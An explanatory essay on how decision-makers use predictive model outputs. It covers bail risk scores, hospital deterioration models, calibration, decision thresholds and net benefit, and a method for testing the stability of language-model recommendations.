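# Predictive models as decision aids or directives: how a decision-maker's hypotheses shape the reading of model outputs

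## What a predictive model tells a decision-maker

A predictive model is a procedure that turns facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown about it. It may be a neural network with millions of parameters or a checklist that a clerk adds up by hand. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will default, hospitals to estimate whether a patient will get worse, and American courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date. The output is usually a probability, or a score that stands in for one. A person still makes the final decision in most of these places, and people have disagreed since at least the 1940s about how much weight to give a statistical estimate in such decisions.

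In an invented case, a hospital model uses the vital signs and blood tests in a ward patient's electronic record to estimate a 20% chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day. The doctor on duty has to decide whether to move the patient to intensive care.

### Prediction, recommendation and decision

The 20% is a prediction, a statement of what will happen or is the case. "Move this patient to intensive care" is a recommendation, a statement of what to do. The decision is what the doctor then orders. The same prediction can lead to different recommendations. Two hospitals could run the same model on the same patient and get 20%, but one might advise transfer above 15% and the other only above 30%, perhaps because it has fewer beds. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", meaning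 that someone has to judge which errors are worse.

In Kentucky's bail system, which Albright studies, the same risk scores could have supported different release rules. The state's checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial. Under a law that took effect in June 2011, judges were to release defendants without money bail if they scored below 14. About 90% of cases fell below that cutoff, yet judges had been granting such release in only 32%. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges already did, and a cutoff of 2 would have required them to be stricter. The legislature chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail.

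A decision requires more than a probability. Fischhoff's *Human Decision Making*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, breaks the usual decision model into four steps: listing the options, working out the consequences of each and how good or bad they are, estimating how likely those consequences are, and combining all of this into a choice. The ward model provides only part of the third step. Its 20% is the risk for similar patients under the care they usually get. The decision-maker still needs to estimate how much intensive care would lower that risk and how much harm a transfer might do. They also need to judge what the bed would be worth to somebody else, which is partly a question of values.

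Many systems show a label or a flag, which falls between a number and a piece of advice. Kentucky's judges never heard the points; a court officer told them over the phone that the risk was "low", "moderate" or "high". Albright notes that such labels only rank risk, so a judge knows that "moderate" is riskier than "low" but not what probability either one implies. A red flag on a ward screen also only ranks risk, and it depends on a threshold that somebody chose. The flag doesn't recommend an action, so it still counts as a prediction, but a busy doctor could easily take it for advice.

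### Four ways to use the same model

Albright places the possible arrangements on a spectrum, from no algorithm to an algorithm whose output determines the decision. The last column below gives the usual names for these formats, with "binding use" for the far end.

| Albright's setting | What happens on the ward | Term |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic information | The doctor has the patient and the chart | None |
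| Predictions only | The screen also shows "20%" | Assistive format |
| Predictions with recommendations | The screen shows "20%" and advises transfer; the doctor may decline | Directive format |
| Rules that fix the outcome | Hospital policy transfers every patient above a set risk | Binding use |

The terms "assistive" and "directive" come from medical research. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) uses a model that estimates a surgical patient's risk of nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia. The paper calls the output format assistive when physicians see only the probability, and directive when they see a recommended action, with or without the probability.

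In the research literature, a "directive" tool gives advice that its user may refuse, although in ordinary speech a directive is an order. Kentucky's bail recommendations were directive in the research sense, because a judge who disagreed only had to give the officer on the phone a reason, and "flight risk" was enough. "Binding use" is a better name for an arrangement in which the output determines the action.

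A system's advice can also become a command without any change to the software. If a hospital investigates every doctor who declines a recommended transfer and never investigates one who accepts, the advice is binding in practice. Albright quotes a school therapist on going against a high-risk alert: "you're just going to let them go?" This is one person's remark and doesn't measure how common such pressure is, but it shows why the wording on the screen doesn't reliably indicate how free the user is to disagree.

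What a study can show depends on which settings it compares. Much of the best-known work compares human judgement alone with an algorithm alone. That comparison is evidence about whether a rule would do better than a judge, but it leaves open how well a judge would do with the score in hand, which is the situation in most courts and hospitals. Other studies give people an algorithm and measure what changes, but the prediction and the recommendation often arrive together, so their effects can't be separated. Kentucky is unusual because its judges could already hear the risk levels before the recommendations began, and Albright estimates that the recommendations by themselves raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

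### What the number means and how good it is

A patient given a 20% chance of deteriorating will either deteriorate or not, so it is unclear what the 20% means. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes at length a 1942 passage in which the psychologist Gordon Allport raised this objection. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport denied that any particular one therefore has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in that person's life will determine whether they reoffend. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the standard reply, which is that if every patient were unique, a physician's memory of earlier patients would be useless too.

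Hill's reply works against anyone who rejects statistics but relies on experience, though it leaves open which earlier patients are relevant. In a model, that depends on the inputs, so a second model with different inputs might give the same patient 35% instead of 20%, even if both are well made. The 20% is best read as the approximate share of patients with similar recorded facts who deteriorate.

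Such a claim is right when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If about 20 of 100 patients with a score of 20% deteriorate, the model is well calibrated at that level. If 40 do, a doctor who reads the score as "one in five" underestimates the risk by half.

Discrimination is a separate property, the model's ability to give higher scores to patients who deteriorate than to those who do not. Suppose five patients score 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the ones at 40% and 15% deteriorate. Pairing each of them with each of the three who stayed well gives six pairs. The patient who deteriorated has the higher score in every pair except the one at 15% and 30%. The C-statistic is therefore five out of six, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

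A model can have either property without the other. Halving all five scores keeps their order, so the C-statistic is still 0.83, but it removes any agreement with real frequencies. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the ward's average risk is perfectly calibrated on that ward but doesn't help in choosing whom to move.

The nausea model shows both properties in real data. When Kappen and colleagues tested the original version at their hospital in Utrecht, its C-statistic was 0.62 and its calibration slope was 0.57. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope well below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The team then adjusted the model to local data and added a predictor for outpatient surgery, which raised the slope to 1.00 but the C-statistic to only 0.68. The probabilities were now believable on average, but the model still ranked the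 wrong patient higher in roughly a third of pairs. The team judged this good enough to use, partly because competing models did no better.

Which property matters more depends on the decision. If intensive care has one free bed and it will certainly go to someone on the ward, the doctor needs the model to rank the patients correctly, even if every probability is too low. If the hospital can open more beds, the level of the probabilities matters too, because someone has to decide how many patients to move. Albright draws the same contrast between housing for homeless people, where a score ranks applicants for a fixed number of places, and bail, where judges also decide how many people to hold.

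Kappen and colleagues warn that even a model that does well on both counts may fail to improve decisions. This is partly because of how people use its output. Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than it merits, by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. Automation neglect is giving the output less weight than its information merits. Over-reliance means accepting model advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting model advice that is right. Because these last two are judged against the correct answer, they are easier to count but harder to interpret. A doctor who gives a good model the weight it deserves will still sometimes accept wrong advice, and each instance counts as over-reliance.

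### Where the subject comes from

The earliest known comparison of a formula with expert judgement concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men paroled from Illinois prisons, such as age and type of offence, and gave each man one point for every fact in his favour. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points went back to crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts but left many cases undecided, whereas the tally covered every man.

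Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 comparisons of this sort in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl (1996) restate the book's central distinction in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Both methods may start from the same facts, but the clinical method combines them informally, in someone's head or at a case conference, while the mechanical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. The mechanical method matched or beat the clinicians in almost all of Meehl's comparisons, and a later review of 136 studies found much the same.

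Recht's rereading of the book stresses how narrowly Meehl framed the question. The book covers problems with a short list of possible outcomes, assumes that the clinician and the formula work from the same data, and judges both by their average success. Recht argues that the formula then wins almost by definition, because a rule fitted to past averages should do well when it is scored on its average. The point is a good one, but it doesn't overturn the practical finding, since a parole board that handles thousands of cases has good reason to care about its average.

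Decision analysis, which developed separately from Meehl's contest over who predicts better, was concerned with what to do with a prediction. *Decision Analysis*, a memoir by one of the field's founders (Raiffa, 2002), traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who had put statistics in terms of decisions and their payoffs, and to Jimmy Savage, whose 1954 book defended probability as personal judgement. At Harvard Business School, Raiffa joined Robert Schlaifer, a classical Greek scholar who had taught himself statistics and decided that its leading authorities were wrong. Many of their students knew little mathematics, so Raiffa drew each problem as a tree, with branches for choices and chance events and a payoff at the end of every path.

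Raiffa began teaching a course called decision analysis in 1964 and published a book under that title in 1968. Ronald Howard at Stanford arrived at the same name independently. According to INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research, Howard's work was prompted by a participant at a General Electric seminar who asked whether his methods could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard (1980), in *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, describes the procedure as a way to represent the decision-maker's information and preferences. On that view, a model's output adds to the decision-maker's information but does not supply the preferences.

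The method had reached hospitals by the mid-1960s, when William Schwartz, a chief of medicine who worked with Raiffa, went round the wards with a hand calculator and half a dozen students, almost drawing decision trees at the bedside. Raiffa and his colleagues also found that human forecasters have calibration problems too. They asked experts, many of them engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford, for ranges that should contain the true value half the time, but the ranges contained it only about a third of the time.

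Neither tradition paid much attention to how people behave once a machine is advising them. Researchers on aviation and industrial control began studying this in the 1990s. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper, used "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for relying on it too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported a worrying gap in performance between those who had the aid and those who flew on instruments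 alone.

The hospital has to settle whether to leave the 20% for the doctor on the ward to weigh, attach advice to it, or use it to determine whether the patient is transferred. A doctor who already suspects a serious infection may read 20% as confirmation, while one who puts the patient's fast pulse down to pain may read the same figure as a false alarm. How a user's beliefs change the meaning of an output is a separate question from what role the output should have, but a hospital can hardly answer one without some view of the other.

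## Stating why the model is being relied on

A doctor who reads 20% on the ward screen learns something about the patient only if they have a reason to rely on the model. They may believe that it has been right about similar patients before, or that its equations follow the way an infection develops. This belief justifies giving the output weight in the decision. It is separate from what the doctor suspects about the patient, which also affects how they read the number.

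How much a doctor should infer from the same output depends on how likely she thinks it is that the model is working properly. Suppose the screen shows a red flag instead of a percentage. When the model works properly, the flag appears for 80% of the patients who will deteriorate and 10% of those who won't, so it is eight times as probable for a patient who will deteriorate (a likelihood ratio of 8). Now suppose the laboratory changed its test codes last week, and the doctor thinks there is an even chance that the model is reading the wrong fields, in which case the flag appears for a random 10% of patients. Averaged over both possibilities, the flag appears for 45% of the patients who will deteriorate and 10% of the others, so the likelihood ratio drops to 4.5. If the doctor knew that the model was reading the wrong fields, the ratio would be 1 and she should ignore the flag.

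### Adequate for what purpose

A belief that justifies one use of a model may not justify another. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, treat modelling as a relation between a part of the world, the model that represents it, and the model's user. The user decides what the model is for. The solar system, for instance, became a model of the atom only when Niels Bohr used it as one. On this view, a model should be good enough for its intended purpose, a standard philosophers call adequacy for purpose, and it can often meet that standard without closely resembling the world.

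Their example is a subway map. Passengers don't mind that the Broadway line isn't orange or that the map gets the distances wrong. But if it showed two nearby stations as a single dot, passengers would plan transfers they couldn't make. And because its distances are wrong, the map would be a poor guide for walking between stations. Likewise, filling one free intensive-care bed and deciding how many beds to open are different purposes.

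It follows that nobody can judge a model until someone has said what it is for. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, asks modellers to specify the purpose, the performance criteria and the context before they try to validate anything. For the invented ward model, a written statement along these lines might read:

> We use this score to decide which patients a senior doctor sees first. We rely on it because, over the past year on these wards, it ranked the patient who deteriorated higher in about four out of five pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not. That record covers adults on general wards who received the usual care. We do not use the score to judge whether intensive care would help. We will stop using it if the laboratory changes its test codes, or if a quarterly check finds that the ranking has clearly worsened.

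Writing down the reason for relying on a model before seeing its output makes it harder to pick a reason that suits the output. Otherwise a doctor who agrees with a score can point to the model's track record, while a doctor who disagrees can dismiss the same score as a rough guide.

### Track record and mechanism

Hospitals and banks mostly rely on a model because of its record with similar cases. If the scores were well calibrated last year, a doctor may treat the next patient who scores 20% as having a one-in-five risk. The doctor doesn't need to know why the model works, and its assumptions may even be false. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) describes DRIVE, a set of programs that scheduled repairs of aircraft parts for the US Air Force. DRIVE assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data showed. Hodges thought this didn't matter as long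 as someone measured how well the repair system performed in real conditions. He warned against testing it in a simulation built on the same assumption, because the simulated parts would fail just as predictably as DRIVE assumed.

A model's track record covers only cases given the usual care, so it can't show what different care would do. It also stops being good evidence when the cases change, for example when the hospital opens a ward for a new kind of patient. Thompson (2025) argues in *Escape from Model Land* that confidence can come from the data within the range of past cases, but beyond that range it has to come from expert judgement about the quality of the model's assumptions.

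For some subjects, a model can never build a track record. According to Hodges and Dewar's *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), doing so requires ample data and a situation that can be observed and measured, with a structure that stays constant over time and when factors outside the model vary. A hospital ward roughly meets these conditions, but a future war does not. The title refers to the risk that, when they are not met, a precise-looking output only restates what the analyst assumed.

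The alternative is to rely on the mechanism. Winsberg and Harvard mention a concrete model of San Francisco Bay, with pumps and salt water, that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s. The Corps wanted to predict what would happen if someone closed off the Golden Gate and turned the bay into a freshwater reservoir. Nobody had done this before, so the engineers had no earlier cases to learn from and had to trust that water in the model would respond to a barrier much as water in the real bay would.

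A decision-maker who trusts a model's mechanism can draw conclusions about conditions that nobody has observed, including the effects of an intervention. A track record alone can't support such conclusions. But trust in the mechanism doesn't make the model's numbers as reliable as tested frequencies, and a single missing factor can make the conclusions wrong. In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes shows how hard it can be to tell where a fault lies. If Copernicus was right that the Earth moves, the stars should appear to shift position over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift and found none, so many of them rejected his theory. The fault was in the test, which assumed that the stars were fairly close and that the instruments of the day could detect the movement.

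More detail doesn't necessarily help. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox", in which a model that includes more of the real processes looks more believable but is harder to test. She cites a 1973 analysis of models that predict how radioactive substances move through ecosystems. As the number of variables grew, the bias due to any one of them shrank, but the measurement errors added up and the predictions became less certain. For military models that rest on very uncertain data, Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, suggest asking whether an analyst can explain the model's structure in real-world terms. This seems a sensible minimum, though a convincing explanation isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

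### Checking and exploring

A doctor can also use the score as a check by examining a patient, deciding that the patient is stable, and only then looking at the score. A score of 60% is a reason to examine the patient again. A score of 5% is somewhat reassuring, but it isn't a fully independent second opinion, because it is based on the same pulse and blood pressure that the doctor used. The check loses most of its value if the doctor sees the score first. A model can be less accurate for this purpose than for setting a probability, because a conflicting score only leads to another look. But if the scores conflicted with the doctor's judgment at random, the extra examinations would waste time.

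People can also use models to check whether their beliefs are consistent with each other. Hodges reports RAND research on simple combat models in which one side withdraws once the other outnumbers it by a set ratio. The rule sounds reasonable, but tiny changes in some inputs led to very different battles. This result was about the modellers' assumptions, and they would need other evidence to learn whether real combat is that unstable.

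People who explore with a model go further and ask what would follow from assumptions they don't necessarily believe. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), by Steven Bankes, distinguishes this from the more familiar practice of putting existing knowledge into a model to make predictions. An exploratory modeller runs computational experiments to help people reason about a system under significant uncertainty. For example, a hospital planning for winter may not know how many flu patients will arrive or how many nurses will fall ill. It could run its model under 1,000 combinations of the two and find that ten extra beds are enough in 950 of them, but too few when both numbers are high. The planners would then know to watch both numbers. They couldn't conclude that the plan has a 95% chance of success, because they chose the combinations and nobody knows how probable each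 one is.

Because there are so many versions of the model, there is no single prediction to test. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* therefore argues that reviewers should judge the research strategy: the set of models, how the analyst sampled from it, and the logic that leads from the runs to the conclusions. If the hospital left out a plausible case, such as a flu strain that mostly affects children, its conclusion could be wrong even if every run was correct.

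Hodges wrote for analysts who had only a bad model, meaning one that is grossly implausible, conflicts with some of the data, or that nobody has been able to test. He thought most combat models were bad in this sense. Bad models could still be useful for keeping data organized, running an automatic system that someone checks independently, selling an idea that the model merely illustrates, or training people to behave in a certain way. They could also prompt new ideas. In that role, he wrote, "a bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth", and the user has to look for evidence elsewhere.

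He made the point by joking that a research team could leave blanks in its briefing charts, pay his 15-year-old nephew to fill them with numbers, and keep the charts for which it could invent a plausible explanation. The team would be in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced the numbers, and the nephew would be much cheaper. The comparison is unfair when a model's parts have been tested separately, but it describes the risk when analysts keep adjusting a model until its output looks reasonable and then present that output as a finding.

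The remaining use on Hodges's list depends on knowing which way the model is wrong. In the combat simulation JANUS, a new weapon worked as advertised, whereas it would perform worse in real combat. The army therefore had a reason to reject a weapon that did badly even in JANUS, but no comparable reason to buy one that did well.

### Whether policy needs predictions

Hodges and Bankes advised people who already had a model, whereas Sarewitz and Pielke (1999), in *Prediction in science and policy*, asked whether governments should pay for predictions at all. They distinguish predictions that test a scientific law, such as the date of an eclipse, from forecasts of how one complicated system will behave at a particular place and time. In their view, the success of the first kind has given the second more authority than it deserves. By 1998 the US Congress had given more than $13 billion to a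 research programme aimed mainly at predicting changes in the global climate, but the political argument over how to respond to them had, if anything, grown worse.

Sarewitz and Pielke list several ways in which relying on prediction can go wrong. Policy-makers may care about something that can't be predicted on a useful scale, as decades of failure with earthquakes suggest. An accurate prediction may also be unnecessary, since good planning reduces hurricane damage whether or not forecasts improve. Politicians can put off a difficult decision while they wait for results, and interested parties can exploit uncertainties that outsiders don't notice. Money spent on prediction also can't be used to monitor what is happening now. They accept, however, that short-term warnings of floods and hurricanes have helped emergency services.

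Part of their case comes from *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), which argues that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, because such systems are never closed. A model may match all the data so far and still fail later, either because small errors grow or because the system itself changes. Taken literally, this applies to the ward model too, but a hospital sees new patients every day and can notice within months that its model has gone wrong, whereas a government choosing a site for nuclear waste can't wait thousands of years to find out. In a later essay, Oreskes recommends using models for "what if" scenarios, including best and worst cases, and avoiding long-range forecasts of a single outcome.

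Boschetti and Symons argued the opposite in *Why the outputs of models should be interpreted as predictions* (2011), where a prediction means a range of likely outcomes. They note that weather forecasts are unreliable beyond five or six days, but people can still predict that they won't need a heavy winter coat for summer in Darwin, in the Australian tropics. Anyone who chooses one plan over another is predicting that it will turn out better. They therefore think the useful question is whether a model predicts better than alternatives such as an expert's unaided judgement. In the only study they knew of that made this comparison, statistical methods did better than experts on average.

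They also dispute the claim that a model with no predictive value can still be good for learning or communication. A pilot who trains on an inaccurate flight simulator learns the wrong way to handle a plane, and may then teach it to others. They argue that a model with unreliable forecasts can't be trusted to explain the past either. Analysts usually reconstruct the past by running the model from many starting points until one run ends where the world is today, but several quite different histories may fit equally well. They suspect that some modellers call their outputs "scenarios" to avoid being held responsible for being wrong.

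Some of this dispute is about what the word "prediction" covers. Both sides use earthquakes as an example, and both describe the same policy. Sarewitz and Pielke say that building codes and land-use planning reduce the damage without any prediction. Boschetti and Symons reply, in effect, that knowing which regions are at risk is a prediction, and that a government can use it to decide where expensive building methods are worth the cost.

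The disagreement over learning is more substantial, and here Boschetti and Symons overstate a good argument. Hodges mentions simulators for training railway engineers that replace the passing telegraph poles with a zebra pattern, because realistic poles flickered on the screen and distracted the trainees. The view can be quite wrong as long as the simulator is right about how the train handles. A model that only prompts questions can be wrong even about its main subject, provided that someone checks the answers elsewhere. But once a government chooses a policy because of the model's output, it is using that output as a prediction, whatever the modellers call it, and the modellers owe the government a reason to believe it.

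### The pneumonia patients with asthma

A model can predict well and still be the wrong one for a decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with a C-statistic of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another system, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

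The pattern was real, because pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They decided against using it on patients, despite its accuracy, because they couldn't see what else it had learned.

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care, but 20% would die at home. For everyone else, the risk is 10% in either place. A model trained on hospital records would give asthma patients a risk of 5% and the others 10%. Both figures would be perfectly calibrated, even on new records from the same hospitals. But a doctor who used them to decide whom to send home would start with the asthma patients, who would be in the most danger there.

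The track record was evidence of how often patients die when they receive the usual hospital care, but the decision required an estimate of how often they would die without it. Anyone writing down the reason for relying on the model would have had to claim that its accuracy for patients in hospital meant it was also accurate for patients at home, and a colleague could have challenged that claim. The same output would have been fine for another purpose, such as forecasting how many pneumonia patients will die next year if treatment stays the same, but acting on it would have changed the outcomes it predicted.

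Doctors could recognise the problem because they know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Further accuracy tests on the same kind of records would not have revealed it. Caruana and colleagues propose models that show how much each factor contributes, so that a doctor can find the asthma term and correct it. This depends on someone recognising that a term is wrong, so an error that surprised nobody would probably stay in the model.

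### Recommendations with no answer to check

The pneumonia researchers could compare their predictions with which patients died. But a manager who asks a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which of two suppliers to choose may never find out whether the advice was right. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging such advice by how widely it holds, which they call its epistemic warrant. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimate it with a series of tests and record the results in a "reliance certificate".

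One example question is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The procedure first repeats the question several times, then rewords it or swaps the order of the options. If the model's recommendation changes at this stage, the certificate reads "No Warrant". The procedure then asks about narrower cases, such as engineering students. If the recommendation changes here, the certificate reads "Conditional Warrant", meaning the user should find out what kind of student they are dealing with. Finally, the procedure asks about broader or neighbouring cases, such as high-school students. If the recommendation changes only at this stage, the certificate reads "Basic Warrant", and if it never changes, "Strong Warrant".

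Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 everyday and professional questions with seven language models. The number of recommendations with No Warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The certificates also revealed instability that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician should sell out a 100-seat venue or sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one, yet both changed their recommendation when the question was repeated and reworded.

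It is harder to show that the certificate measures what it should. On 40 further questions that experts had sorted in advance, the average category generally rose in the expected order, but individual certificates matched the experts' category only 30% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. Recommendations also tended to have stronger warrant on questions where people agreed. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models and too weak to be significant for the seventh. Agreement among people is an imperfect measure, though, because language models learn from what people write and could consistently reproduce a popular mistake.

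In effect, the certificate checks the model's consistency with itself, so a model that is consistently wrong about something can pass every test. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might earn Strong Warrant for everything, and suggest trying each model on a wide range of questions before using it. This would catch a model that never revises its answers, but might well miss one that is generally sound and consistently wrong about asthma. They also say that the certificate doesn't settle whether to act, since the same category may be enough for a minor decision that is easy to reverse but not for one with high stakes.

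## Turning a predicted probability into a choice

Suppose the doctor has good reason to rely on the ward model. Whether a 20% risk justifies moving the patient then depends on how bad it would be to move someone needlessly and to keep someone on the ward who then deteriorates. Decision analysts assign a number to how bad each mistake is and choose the option with the lower average loss.

### Expected loss and the action threshold

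The doctor can transfer the patient or keep them on the ward, and the patient will either deteriorate or stay well. To keep the arithmetic simple, transferring a patient who deteriorates and keeping one who stays well both count as zero loss. C1 is the loss from a needless transfer, and C2 is the loss from keeping a patient who needed one. Suppose the hospital considers the second mistake nine times as bad as the first, so C1 = 1 and C2 = 9. Only the ratio affects the choice, so the unit doesn't matter.

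| Option | Loss if the patient deteriorates (20%) | Loss if the patient stays well (80%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Stay | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |

The expected loss of a choice is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Over many patients with a 20% risk, the hospital would lose an average of 0.8 per patient by transferring them and 1.8 by keeping them, so transfer is the better choice.

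For any probability p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C1 for a transfer and p × C2 for staying. Transfer is better when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1. The two are equal at the action threshold:

p* = C1 / (C1 + C2)

With losses of 1 and 9, the threshold is 10%. If intensive care is nearly full, a needless transfer could take the last bed from someone else, so the hospital might set C1 at 3, which raises the threshold to 3/12, or 25%. The expected loss is now 2.4 for a transfer and still 1.8 for staying, so the same patient with the same prediction should stay. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends considering beds and staffing when setting alert thresholds. Software that always advised transfer above 10% would use the losses for a night with free beds even when the unit was nearly full. Every recommendation assumes some values for the losses, even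 if the person who chose the cutoff never wrote them down.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into clinical medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their formula as 1/(1 + B/H). B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off treatment leaves one who doesn't have it. H corresponds to C1 and B to C2, so the two formulas are equivalent. The definition of B also shows that C2 should include only the loss that a transfer would avoid. If the loss from deterioration is 12 on the ward and 3 in intensive care, C2 is 9. If intensive care made no difference, C2 would be zero, and even certain deterioration wouldn't justify a transfer.

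Thresholds vary widely in practice. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter for the US National Academies, considers patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the contrast agent used in the definitive test. Many physicians would give them blood thinners at a probability of only 5% to 10%. In an example from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors want to be nearly certain before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, points out that a criminal verdict has the same structure, with conviction in place of aggressive treatment. A court that considered a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would need a 90% probability of guilt.

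Doctors use intensive care to prevent the deterioration that the ward model predicts, which is a further complication. Some patients will deteriorate even after a transfer, and everyone transferred bears its risks. For preventive treatments, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a threshold equal to the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the share of events that it prevents. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, treatment is worthwhile for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%.

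This example assumes that the side effect and the heart attack are equally bad. A patient who considered the side effect twice as bad would double both thresholds. Established cutoffs don't always have such a clear basis. Many guidelines classify a five-year risk of a further blood clot as high if it is above 30% and low if it is 3% or less, but Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how these figures were calculated.

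### What the prediction is worth

A prediction is useful only if it can change what somebody does. Suppose the ward model gives 20% of patients a 20% risk of deteriorating and the other 80% a 5% risk, and that both figures are well calibrated. Out of 100 patients, four in the first group and four in the second will deteriorate, a base rate of 8%.

Without the model, the hospital would have to assign every patient the same 8% risk. With C1 = 1 and C2 = 9, this is below the 10% threshold, so everyone stays and the expected loss is 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 per patient. With the model, the high-risk group moves to intensive care. Needless transfers then contribute 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16 to the expected loss, and the patients who stay contribute 0.8 × 0.05 × 9 = 0.36. The total is 0.52, so the model reduces the expected loss by 0.20 per patient.

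When intensive care is nearly full and C1 is 3, both groups are below the 25% threshold. Everyone stays with or without the model, and the expected loss is 0.72 either way, so the model doesn't help on its own, even though its predictions are as accurate as before. It could still help when combined with other information about a patient. But if the doctors kept following advice to transfer everyone above 10%, the expected loss would rise to 0.84, and the hospital would be better off without the advice.

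In this simplified case, a perfect forecast would remove the loss, so it is worth 0.72. Analysts call this figure the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that it is an upper limit on what anyone could expect to gain from learning more. On a quiet night, using the ward model gains a little over a quarter of it.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary medical test. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes patients with typical angina, who have a 90% chance of coronary artery disease before an exercise test. An abnormal result raises the probability to 98% and a normal result lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at probabilities well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision. A test that carries risks must be more useful to be worthwhile, so *The threshold approach to clinical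 decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, derives two thresholds. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

Hospitals can do these calculations before they install a model. Kappen and colleagues recommend a decision-analytic study before a costly trial of a model's effect on patients, partly because there are too many models to test each one in a large trial.

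### Net benefit and decision curves

The ward calculation used one pair of losses at a time. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, repeats it for a range of thresholds. At each threshold, the analyst counts the patients who would rightly receive the intervention (true positives) and those who would receive it needlessly (false positives). The score is called net benefit:

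net benefit = (true positives / patients) − (false positives / patients) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

The last fraction is the odds at the threshold, which equals C1/C2. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless transfers cancel out one useful one. Vickers and colleagues compare this fraction to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to convert costs in euros into dollars before subtracting them from sales.

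Using the model with a 10% threshold sends 20 of 100 ward patients to intensive care, four who need it and 16 who don't. The net benefit is 4 − 16/9, or about 2.2 per 100 patients, which is equivalent to finding 2.2 deteriorating patients with no needless transfers. Multiplying the net benefit per patient, 0.022, by C2 gives 0.20, the same saving as before. The table shows the same calculation at other thresholds.

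| Threshold | Transfer everyone | Transfer nobody | Follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 6% | 2.1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 15% | −8.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 25% | −22.7 | 0 | 0 |

A decision curve is a graph of these columns. The ward model beats both simple policies only at thresholds between 5% and 20%. At lower thresholds, every patient's risk is high enough for a transfer, and at higher thresholds, no patient's is.

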